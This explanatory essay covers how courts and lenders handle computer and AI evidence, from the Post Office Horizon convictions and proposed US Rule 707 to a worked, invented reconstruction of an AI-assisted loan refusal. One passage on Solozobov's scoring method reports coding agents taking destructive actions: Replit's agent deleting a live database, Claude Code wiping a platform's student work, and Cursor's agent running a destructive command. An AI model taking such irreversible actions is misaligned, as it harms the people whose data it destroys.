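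In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office in the High Court. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He called the robustness of the next version questionable and found the one introduced in 2017 much better. The court examined 29 alleged faults, and even the Post Office's expert accepted strong evidence that about a dozen had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

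The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions it considered in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021. It held that these 39 defendants could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them was an affront to the court's conscience. It upheld the other three convictions because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon being reliable.

Jo Hamilton, the lead appellant, ran a village shop where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office's investigator found no evidence of theft in the printouts and accounts, but the Post Office charged her with theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

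Fujitsu held detailed audit data that could have helped test such shortfalls. The Post Office had to request this data, and its contract limited how many requests it could make each year without paying extra. In many of the cases that reached the Court of Appeal, the Post Office had never obtained the data, and the sub-postmasters couldn't get it themselves.

A system that is right nearly all the time can still be poor evidence in the cases that reach court. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts monthly, and the software gets one account in 2,000 wrong by showing a false shortfall. It is 99.95 per cent accurate, but it produces 72 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 72, half the shortfalls are false. An investigator needs evidence from outside the accounts, such as a delivery note, to tell which shortfalls are real.

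### The English presumption

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The Post Office therefore didn't have to begin each prosecution by proving that Horizon worked.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000. Green (2023) writes in *Computer says guilty* that the common law presumption then returned, so defendants again had to show that the computer had gone wrong. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post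 Office had argued for the repeal and started its Horizon prosecutions in the year it took effect.

In principle, the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to cast doubt on the computer's reliability, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer worked. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence is rarely available to someone without access to the system. A sub-postmaster, for example, could print her branch's reports but not search Fujitsu's fault records.

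The ministry gives two reasons for caution. Computer evidence appears in cases from complex fraud to driving offences, and the ministry warned that having to prove every device reliable could affect how quickly cases finish, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. New Law Journal reports that the ministry also blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption might not have prevented.

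The second argument has some merit, because section 69 was easy to satisfy. In *Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's tills had been working. The Post Office could probably have found a witness to say the same about Horizon. But the defence could then have questioned that witness, and would have had a better chance of learning about Horizon's faults.

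*PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism of the presumption to AI systems. "Operating correctly" is an especially weak assurance for a language model, which can run without malfunctioning and still misread a salary.

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on reform. It suggested that the law might treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generated. Courts would then not need a hearing on the reliability of every phone, although many company logs contain both kinds of evidence.

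In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed reinstating section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. The law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the proposal (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti brought a revised version in March, which Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if:

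- nobody challenged it;
- the court thought that nobody reasonably could; or
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, read out comparisons that the minister had sent him. In France, for example, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols. He said that criminal justice in these countries still functioned. He had the impression that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister's reply. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system, a problem that new rules would still have to solve.

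The bill became law on 8 May (UK Parliament, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's May agenda (2026) included an item on computer evidence, but it was about encouraging compliance with existing conditions. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect in October, left the parts on expert and hearsay evidence unchanged. The presumption therefore still applies, nearly two years after the ministry began its review.

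### Authentication in US federal courts

In US federal courts, the party offering a record must first show that it is authentic. The standard is low: the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. Three rules matter most for computer records:

- **Rule 901(b)(9)** lets a party authenticate a record by describing the process or system that made it and showing that it produces an accurate result.
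- **Rule 902(13)** lets a qualified person certify this in writing, so that no witness has to come to court just to authenticate the record.
- **Rule 902(14)** allows a similar certificate for data copied from a device or file, usually because the hashes of the copy and the original match.

A party using either kind of certificate must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record beforehand.

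Rule 901(b)(9) is a test of authenticity, but the words "accurate result" make it look like a test of reliability. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that the rule confuses the two. The committee that drafts the evidence rules says that passing this test isn't enough to make AI evidence admissible where the court also has to assess reliability. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a Rule 902(13) certificate doesn't prevent the other side from objecting that the information is unreliable. A Rule 902(14) certificate establishes even less, because it shows only that a copy matches the original, which may itself be false.

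Rule 702 tests reliability, but only for expert testimony. If an expert relies on an AI system, the party calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. What happens when no expert testifies is less clear. *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

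The rule against hearsay restricts out-of-court statements mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because no one can cross-examine a machine. Bellin, however, looks to hearsay law for a solution in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's own solution was a new Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report used to show that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

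Many commenters on the draft thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, the term would include a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

They also disagreed about whether Rule 707 was necessary. Thomas Allman, a former general counsel, called it premature in testimony for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), because parties might not routinely offer generative AI evidence without an expert. He preferred a separate rule presuming "black-box" evidence inadmissible. The American Bar Association considered Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But the American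 Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Another objection, made in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), was that the rule would probably backfire by encouraging unreliable evidence. Roth replied that parties can already offer AI output without an expert. She seems right about the law, but a rule that describes how to do this may still lead more lawyers to try it.

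In May 2026 the committee revised the draft so that it covers only "artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence would have to show that it:

- will help the judge or jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances the court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the draft note says the court should usually find its method unproven, unless validation studies or similar evidence show a low error rate.

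The revised draft defines AI more narrowly, as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". This probably leaves out software like Horizon that records deliveries and adds up cash, even though nobody in a Horizon trial could have checked the accounts by looking at the printout.

The committee decided to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting before sending the revised draft out for comment, partly to find out whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party facing AI evidence must rely on the existing rules.

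### A log entry, a replay and a model's explanation

Suppose the applicant's dispute came before a US federal court, and the lender offered the officer's log entry, a replay of the system, and an explanation that the model wrote in December.

| Item | Authentic? | Reliable? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry, "bank statements reviewed" | A certificate and a matching hash would probably be enough | Not if the software writes this whenever she clicks "confirm" | It may prove a click, but not that she read anything |
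| Replay that gives 54 again | The tester can identify the files and the output | Only if the model, settings and input match those used in March | It supports the recorded score, but not the income behind it |
| Model's explanation, "income too low" | A saved transcript shows what the model wrote | Nobody has tested whether the explanation matches the cause | It is weak evidence of the cause without a test that changes the income |

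The lender could authenticate the log entry with a Rule 902(13) certificate. The applicant should then ask for the line of code that produces the words "bank statements reviewed". If the officer typed a note herself, it is a person's statement, and the lender would need an exception to the hearsay rule. The usual exception covers regular business records, but the applicant can defeat it by showing that the circumstances make the note untrustworthy.

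The lender's purpose also matters. It may offer the score of 54 only to show what the system produced. If it instead offers the score to prove that the applicant couldn't afford the loan, it is using the system much like an expert witness and should have to show that the system predicts repayment reliably. Proposed Rule 707 would apply only to the second use.

A replay normally needs an expert who can explain the version, the saved input and any differences from March. A technician who only ran it could report the result but couldn't answer questions about those differences. The applicant's expert should therefore have a chance to repeat the test.

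The model's explanation is the weakest of the three. If the loan officer reads it out, Bellin's gap appears, because she isn't an expert and nobody can cross-examine the model. The lender should have to support the explanation with experiments like the one that corrected the income and compared refusal rates. If the reasoning the model wrote in March mentions "€320", that is at least good evidence that the wrong figure reached the model.

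### What a challenger should ask for

The draft note to Rule 707 lists questions for a judge, including what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A challenger can turn these into requests now, even though the rule isn't in force. Horizon suggests four that matter most:

- **Error reports.** She should ask for every known fault in reading income figures, including complaints from other lenders and faults that the software company considers fixed. Each sub-postmaster saw only her own shortfall, while the people with the fault records could see that other branches had the same problem.
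- **Change history.** This should cover the model, the instructions, the settings and the code that reads bank statements, from the last tests before March until the present. A repair in April could reveal a fault that existed in March.
- **Who could edit records.** The list should include suppliers' staff and shared administrator accounts, with the log of what they did. She should also ask whether a change made by a supplier would appear under the officer's name.
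- **Test results for similar cases.** Suppose the software company tested 2,000 bank statements and found 10 errors, an accuracy of 99.5 per cent. If 8 of those errors came from 40 scanned statements, the error rate for scans was 20 per cent. An applicant who uploaded a scan should be given the second figure.

The supplier may say it doesn't have all of this. At the January 2026 hearing, a witness asked the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules whether OpenAI would have to disclose training materials or source code when another company's product runs on ChatGPT. The applicant can often avoid that dispute by asking for less. To show that the system misread her salary, she needs the bank statement, the extracted figure and the fault reports, none of which would reveal how the model works.

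She can also use her employer's payslip and her bank's own copy of the statement, which the lender and its suppliers didn't create.

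## Assembling the file for one decision: a worked example

A lender can find out whether it could meet such requests before anybody makes them. In March 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposed in The Regulatory Review that organisations hold regular "proof drills". A team from several departments takes one recent case that an AI system influenced and tries to reconstruct it from records within a fixed time, such as 72 hours. An independent reviewer should then be able to follow the file from beginning to end. It has four parts:

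- **What happened:** the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all with their times.
- **The system in force:** the model or build, its instructions, the settings that mattered, and the approval of important changes.
- **The inputs relied on:** the information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from.
- **Who was accountable:** the person responsible for review, the checks that took place, monitoring figures for the period, and the reasons for any later changes.

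The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse emergencies because a written plan may not work in practice. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a guide to designing and evaluating these exercises. Regulators could also request a file during a routine examination. If the team can't produce one, Bouzoukas would have the organisation name someone to fix the gap and then repeat the drill. He wouldn't treat the failure as proof of wrongdoing. That seems wise, because staff who expect punishment will choose easy cases for the drill.

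Using a recent case also makes the drill too easy, because last week's model is probably still running and nobody has deleted last week's logs. Since complaints often arrive months later, the lender should sometimes draw a case at random from the previous year.

### Scoring the evidence

The team also has to decide whether its file is good enough. Solozobov's Decision Evidence Maturity Model is a method for doing this, based on the warning that a log may not contain the answer. It starts from one question about one decision and checks seven kinds of evidence: the inputs, the policy that applied, who acted and on what authority, the system's permissions and settings, its reasoning, the action, and the situation afterwards.

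Full evidence counts as 1, partial evidence as 0.5 by default, and unrecoverable evidence as 0. The reasoning always counts as 1, because the method replaces it with a description of what the system was allowed to do. Completeness is the average of the seven values.

Solozobov tested the method on 140 synthetic scenarios with an open-source program, *Decision Trace Reconstructor* (2026). Average completeness ranged from 53.6 per cent, for groups of agents working across separate software platforms, to 100 per cent, for conventional systems with a clear decision point. He also applied it to public accounts of three incidents involving coding agents. In one, Replit's agent deleted a company's live database. In another, Claude Code wiped an online course platform, including two and a half years of student work. The operator restored the work from backups. The third account was an anonymous forum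 post about a destructive command from Cursor's agent.

All three scored the same. The accounts established who had acted and what the agent did, gave partial evidence of the inputs and the aftermath, and left out the policy and permissions:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1) / 7 = 57.1 per cent

Solozobov describes the results on the synthetic scenarios as "implementation behaviour, not external validation". He wrote the scenarios, the scoring rules and the theory behind both, so the results partly reflect his assumptions. Nobody independently checked the verdicts. The formula is also lenient, since a file with no evidence would still score 14 per cent for the reasoning.

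*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) also reports a smaller pilot, which applied the same program to sample logs in six suppliers' formats. Completeness ranged from 42.9 to 85.7 per cent, equivalent to three and six of the seven kinds of evidence. One sample per format can't show which supplier is best, but the range suggests that a lender should check what its supplier's logs contain before relying on them.

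The method's overall rating is more useful than the average. The method rates each kind of evidence on five levels, from assembling records by hand after a challenge to continuously monitoring whether the records would be sufficient. The overall rating is the lowest level among the kinds of evidence the question needs, so a perfect record of the model can't make up for a missing record of the reviewer.

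### An invented refusal

This case and all its test results are invented. The lender and applicant are different from those in the earlier example. The system has two models so that the example covers one whose output the lender can repeat exactly and one whose output it can't.

On 14 April 2026, a supply teacher applies for a €9,000 loan. A language model reads his bank statements and writes a summary with a field for regular income. A separate scoring model combines that field with his application form and credit file, and gives him a score of 0.41. The lender refuses applications that score below 0.45. An employee reviews the file for 38 seconds and confirms the refusal. The lender's policy requires a second review for any score within 0.05 of the threshold, and his is 0.04 away.

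In November, he complains, saying that he has a steady income and doubts that anybody looked at his statements. The software supplier has replaced the language model twice since April, but the April version was an open model and the supplier kept a copy.

### Fixing the questions and the timeline

The lender's team writes down its questions before opening the records, so that nobody can quietly drop an awkward one:

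1. Did the system give a score of 0.41, and was the threshold 0.45 that day?
2. Did the system miss his income, and did that change the score?
3. What did the reviewer see and open?
4. Did a second person review the file?

It also writes down opposing answers to each question. Sunde and Franqueira (2023), in *Adding transparency to uncertainty*, recommend this for digital evidence in criminal cases. They cite an earlier experiment in which forensic examiners analysed the same evidence file and disagreed about whether the suspect had committed a crime. Each report considered only one explanation. Under their method, an examiner must consider every piece of evidence under both hypotheses, and then look for weaknesses and missing evidence.

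The team then puts the events in order. The supplier's log uses UTC, while the lender's logs use local time, which is two hours ahead in April. After the team corrects for the difference, the letter software still seems to have produced the refusal letter at 09:16:30, two and a half minutes before the reviewer confirmed the refusal. If that order is right, her review was only a formality.

The explanation is a slow clock in the letter software. The case software notifies the letter software of each confirmed refusal, and the letter log shows all 40 of that day's notifications arriving four minutes before the case software sent them. The team adds four minutes to the letter log's times and keeps the original times in the file.

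| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Language model writes "no regular income found" | Supplier's log |
| 09:14:06 | Software creates a missing-income warning | Supplier's log |
| 09:14:07 | Scoring model gives 0.41 | Supplier's log |
| 09:14:08 | Case software marks the file "second review required" | Case log, two hours subtracted |
| 09:18:22 | Reviewer opens the file | Case log, two hours subtracted |
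| 09:19:00 | Reviewer confirms the refusal | Case log, two hours subtracted |
| 09:20:30 | Letter software produces the refusal letter | Letter log, two hours subtracted and four minutes added |

The 38 seconds would be right even if the case software's clock were wrong by an hour, because both times come from that clock.

### Checking for changes

The decision record contains the bank statements, the instructions, the summary, the other inputs and the score. Its hash matches one that an independent authority time-stamped at 10:00 UTC on the day of the refusal, so the team can rule out later changes.

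The case log has no such protection, and two administrators can edit it. It shows that the reviewer opened the summary but not the bank statements. The team checks this against the log of the document store, which another department runs, and finds no request for the statements from her account that day. The lender also had little reason to forge an entry that makes its review look careless.

### Replaying the score and the summary

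The supplier runs the archived scoring model on the recorded inputs, including the original summary's income field. The score is again 0.41, matching the record to the last stored digit. The lender's configuration history confirms that the threshold was 0.45.

To check the income, the team gets a fresh copy of the statements from the applicant's bank. They show that a staffing agency paid him €2,400 at the end of January, February and March. When the supplier changes only the income field to €2,400, the scoring model gives 0.52. The application would therefore have passed the threshold if the income had not been missing.

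To test the summary, the supplier runs the April version of the language model 20 times on the recorded statements, with the same instructions and settings but new seeds. The lender and the applicant agree beforehand to compare only the income field, because nothing else in the summary reaches the scoring model. In 17 runs the income field again shows no regular income, and in the other three it shows the €2,400.

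The 17 runs support the record and suggest that the model usually made this mistake with his statements. But the other three matter to the applicant because each would have given him a score of 0.52. They make up 15 per cent of the runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 38 per cent. The supplier also had to use newer server software, so the true rate in April could have been different.

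A manager has meanwhile run the statements through the current language model, which finds the income every time. This result may help the lender reconsider the loan, but it is not evidence of what the April version did.

### Recovering the screen and looking for the second review

According to the supplier's log, the software created a missing-income warning, but no warning appears when the team rebuilds the reviewer's screen from the stored template and the applicant's data. The log entry is therefore not enough to establish that the reviewer ignored a warning. The template displayed the warning only if the income field contained a zero, and the applicant's was blank. A screenshot of another application from the same week shows the same fault. The notes for the next version of the template, released on 6 May, include "show warning when income is blank".

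The reviewer's screen still showed "no regular income found", so she had some reason to open the statements, but she doesn't remember the case.

It is harder to establish whether the second review took place. The configuration history shows that the control was switched on, and it marked six files that day. Five of them have an entry from a second officer, but the applicant's has none. The team searches the second officers' work queue and shared mailbox and finds nothing. The software didn't wait for a second review before producing the letter, so it produced it 90 seconds after the first reviewer's click.

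A missing entry could mean that nobody did the review or that the software failed to record it. Solozobov acknowledges that his method can't tell which. US federal courts may accept a missing business record as evidence that something didn't happen, if the business regularly kept such records and nothing makes them seem untrustworthy. vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car, where prosecutors can use the lack of a rental record to show that no customer had rented it. The same reasoning is fairly strong here because of the five other entries, and because a second officer would have had only 90 seconds to finish the review before the software produced the letter.

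### Grading the claims

Sunde and Franqueira grade evidence from one to five on both credibility and relevance. Credibility is how far the examiner can believe the evidence, and relevance is how strongly it would support the hypothesis if it were true. The overall grade is the lower of the two. For example, the log entry for the reviewer's click is credible but has little relevance to whether she thought about the application, so it is weak evidence that she did.

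The lender can use four simpler grades for its findings. A claim is *shown* if checked records or tests establish it and leave no realistic alternative. It is *supported* if the evidence favours it but a realistic alternative remains. It is *not shown* if the available evidence doesn't establish it, and *contradicted* if specific records conflict with it.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
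| The system gave 0.41, below the threshold of 0.45 | Shown | Time-stamped decision record, configuration history, exact replay |
| The applicant had a regular income | Shown | His bank's own copy of the statements |
| The missing income put the score below the threshold | Shown | Replay with only the income changed gives 0.52 |
| The April language model wrote the recorded summary | Supported | Version in the decision record, 17 of 20 replays |
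| Another run could have put him above the threshold | Supported | 3 of 20 replays, on newer server software |
| The reviewer saw the missing-income warning | Contradicted | Rebuilt screen, screenshot of a similar file, notes for the May version |
| The reviewer opened the bank statements | Contradicted | Case log, document store's log |
| The reviewer gave the application proper thought | Not shown | A click after 38 seconds, with no note |
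| A second officer reviewed the file | Not shown | No entry in the case log, work queue or mailbox |
| Nobody did a second review before the letter | Supported | Entries on the five other files, 90 seconds between click and letter |

The two rows on the second review are opposing answers to the question of whether it happened. The lender can't rely on a review it can't show, but it also shouldn't state as fact that nobody did one, because an entry could have gone missing.

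Even if the second officer's entry had turned up, the lender would still have needed to know what she did. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the auditing profession, notes that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. An auditor would look for the steps she took to investigate any problems.

### The finding

The lender could defend the following finding:

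> On 14 April 2026, the lender's system scored this application 0.41, below the threshold of 0.45, so the lender refused it. The system had missed a regular income of €2,400 a month. With that income included, the same scoring model gives 0.52. An employee confirmed the refusal after 38 seconds without opening the bank statements. A software fault hid a warning about the missing income from her. The lender's policy required a second review, but there is no record of one, and the evidence suggests that none took place before the letter was produced. In later tests, the language model usually made the same mistake, but the tests could not reproduce the original conditions exactly. The lender will reassess the application.

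The finding doesn't show that the applicant would have got the loan, because a reviewer could have refused him for another reason even with a score of 0.52.

The policy documents alone would have given a much more reassuring account, in which a tested model assessed his application, a trained employee made the decision, and a second officer checked it because the score was close to the threshold. That account accurately describes what should have happened. *A Policy Is Not Evidence* (Kavalir, 2026) warns that a policy promising human review is only an assertion, and cites a law firm that was sanctioned in a US federal case and couldn't produce evidence of the oversight it had promised.

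The policies may not cover the part that failed. US bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that generative AI is outside its scope. A US bank that limited its own policy in the same way could have extensive test records for the scoring model but nothing on the language model that missed the income.

### Common errors

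The most tempting mistake is to fill a gap in the file from memory. Suppose the second officer says in November that she always does her reviews the same day. She may be honest, but her habit doesn't establish what she did in this case. Similarly, under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, a standard on the records that auditors must keep, an oral explanation alone isn't persuasive evidence of work that the auditor's file doesn't show, though it can help clarify written evidence.

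English judges have debated how much weight memory deserves. In a commercial case described in 1 Crown Office Row's *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2021), Mr Justice Leggatt preferred to base findings on documents and known or probable facts, and to rely little, if at all, on what witnesses recalled of conversations. Lord Justice Popplewell suggests in *Judging Truth from Memory* that recollection may now be undervalued. The lender should therefore ask the officer and keep her answer, but label it as a recollection from November. It shouldn't add a review to the April log. Under the auditing standard, anything added to a finished file must carry the date, the preparer's name, and the reason.

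Another mistake is to treat a replay as the original event. Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, reminds examiners that they are "observing results of an event, not the event itself". Sunde and Franqueira illustrate this with a fictional arson case. A suspect's phone recorded a walk of 1,250 metres, halfway between the 900-metre route he claimed to have taken and the 1,600-metre route past the fire. When he walked both routes again, the phone recorded 730 and 1,390 metres, which pointed to the longer route. Sunde and Franqueira lowered their grade for that evidence because only the suspect could say how he had carried the phone that night. The newer server software is a similar reason to grade the 20 summaries as support rather than proof.

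An average can also hide a file's main problem, even when it covers only that file's evidence. Suppose the team scored this file with Solozobov's formula, giving full marks for the inputs, policy, action and aftermath, and half marks for the people involved and the system's settings. With the automatic mark for reasoning, the file would score 6 out of 7, or 86 per cent, without a second review.

Finally, the team should keep records that don't fit its conclusion, even if it is tempted to leave them out. The auditing standard requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their conclusions on significant matters, along with a record of what they did about it. Here, that means keeping the letter log's original times, the manager's test of the current model and all 20 summaries. If the lender reported only the 17 that agreed with the record, the applicant's expert could repeat the test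 and find the income the lender had left out.
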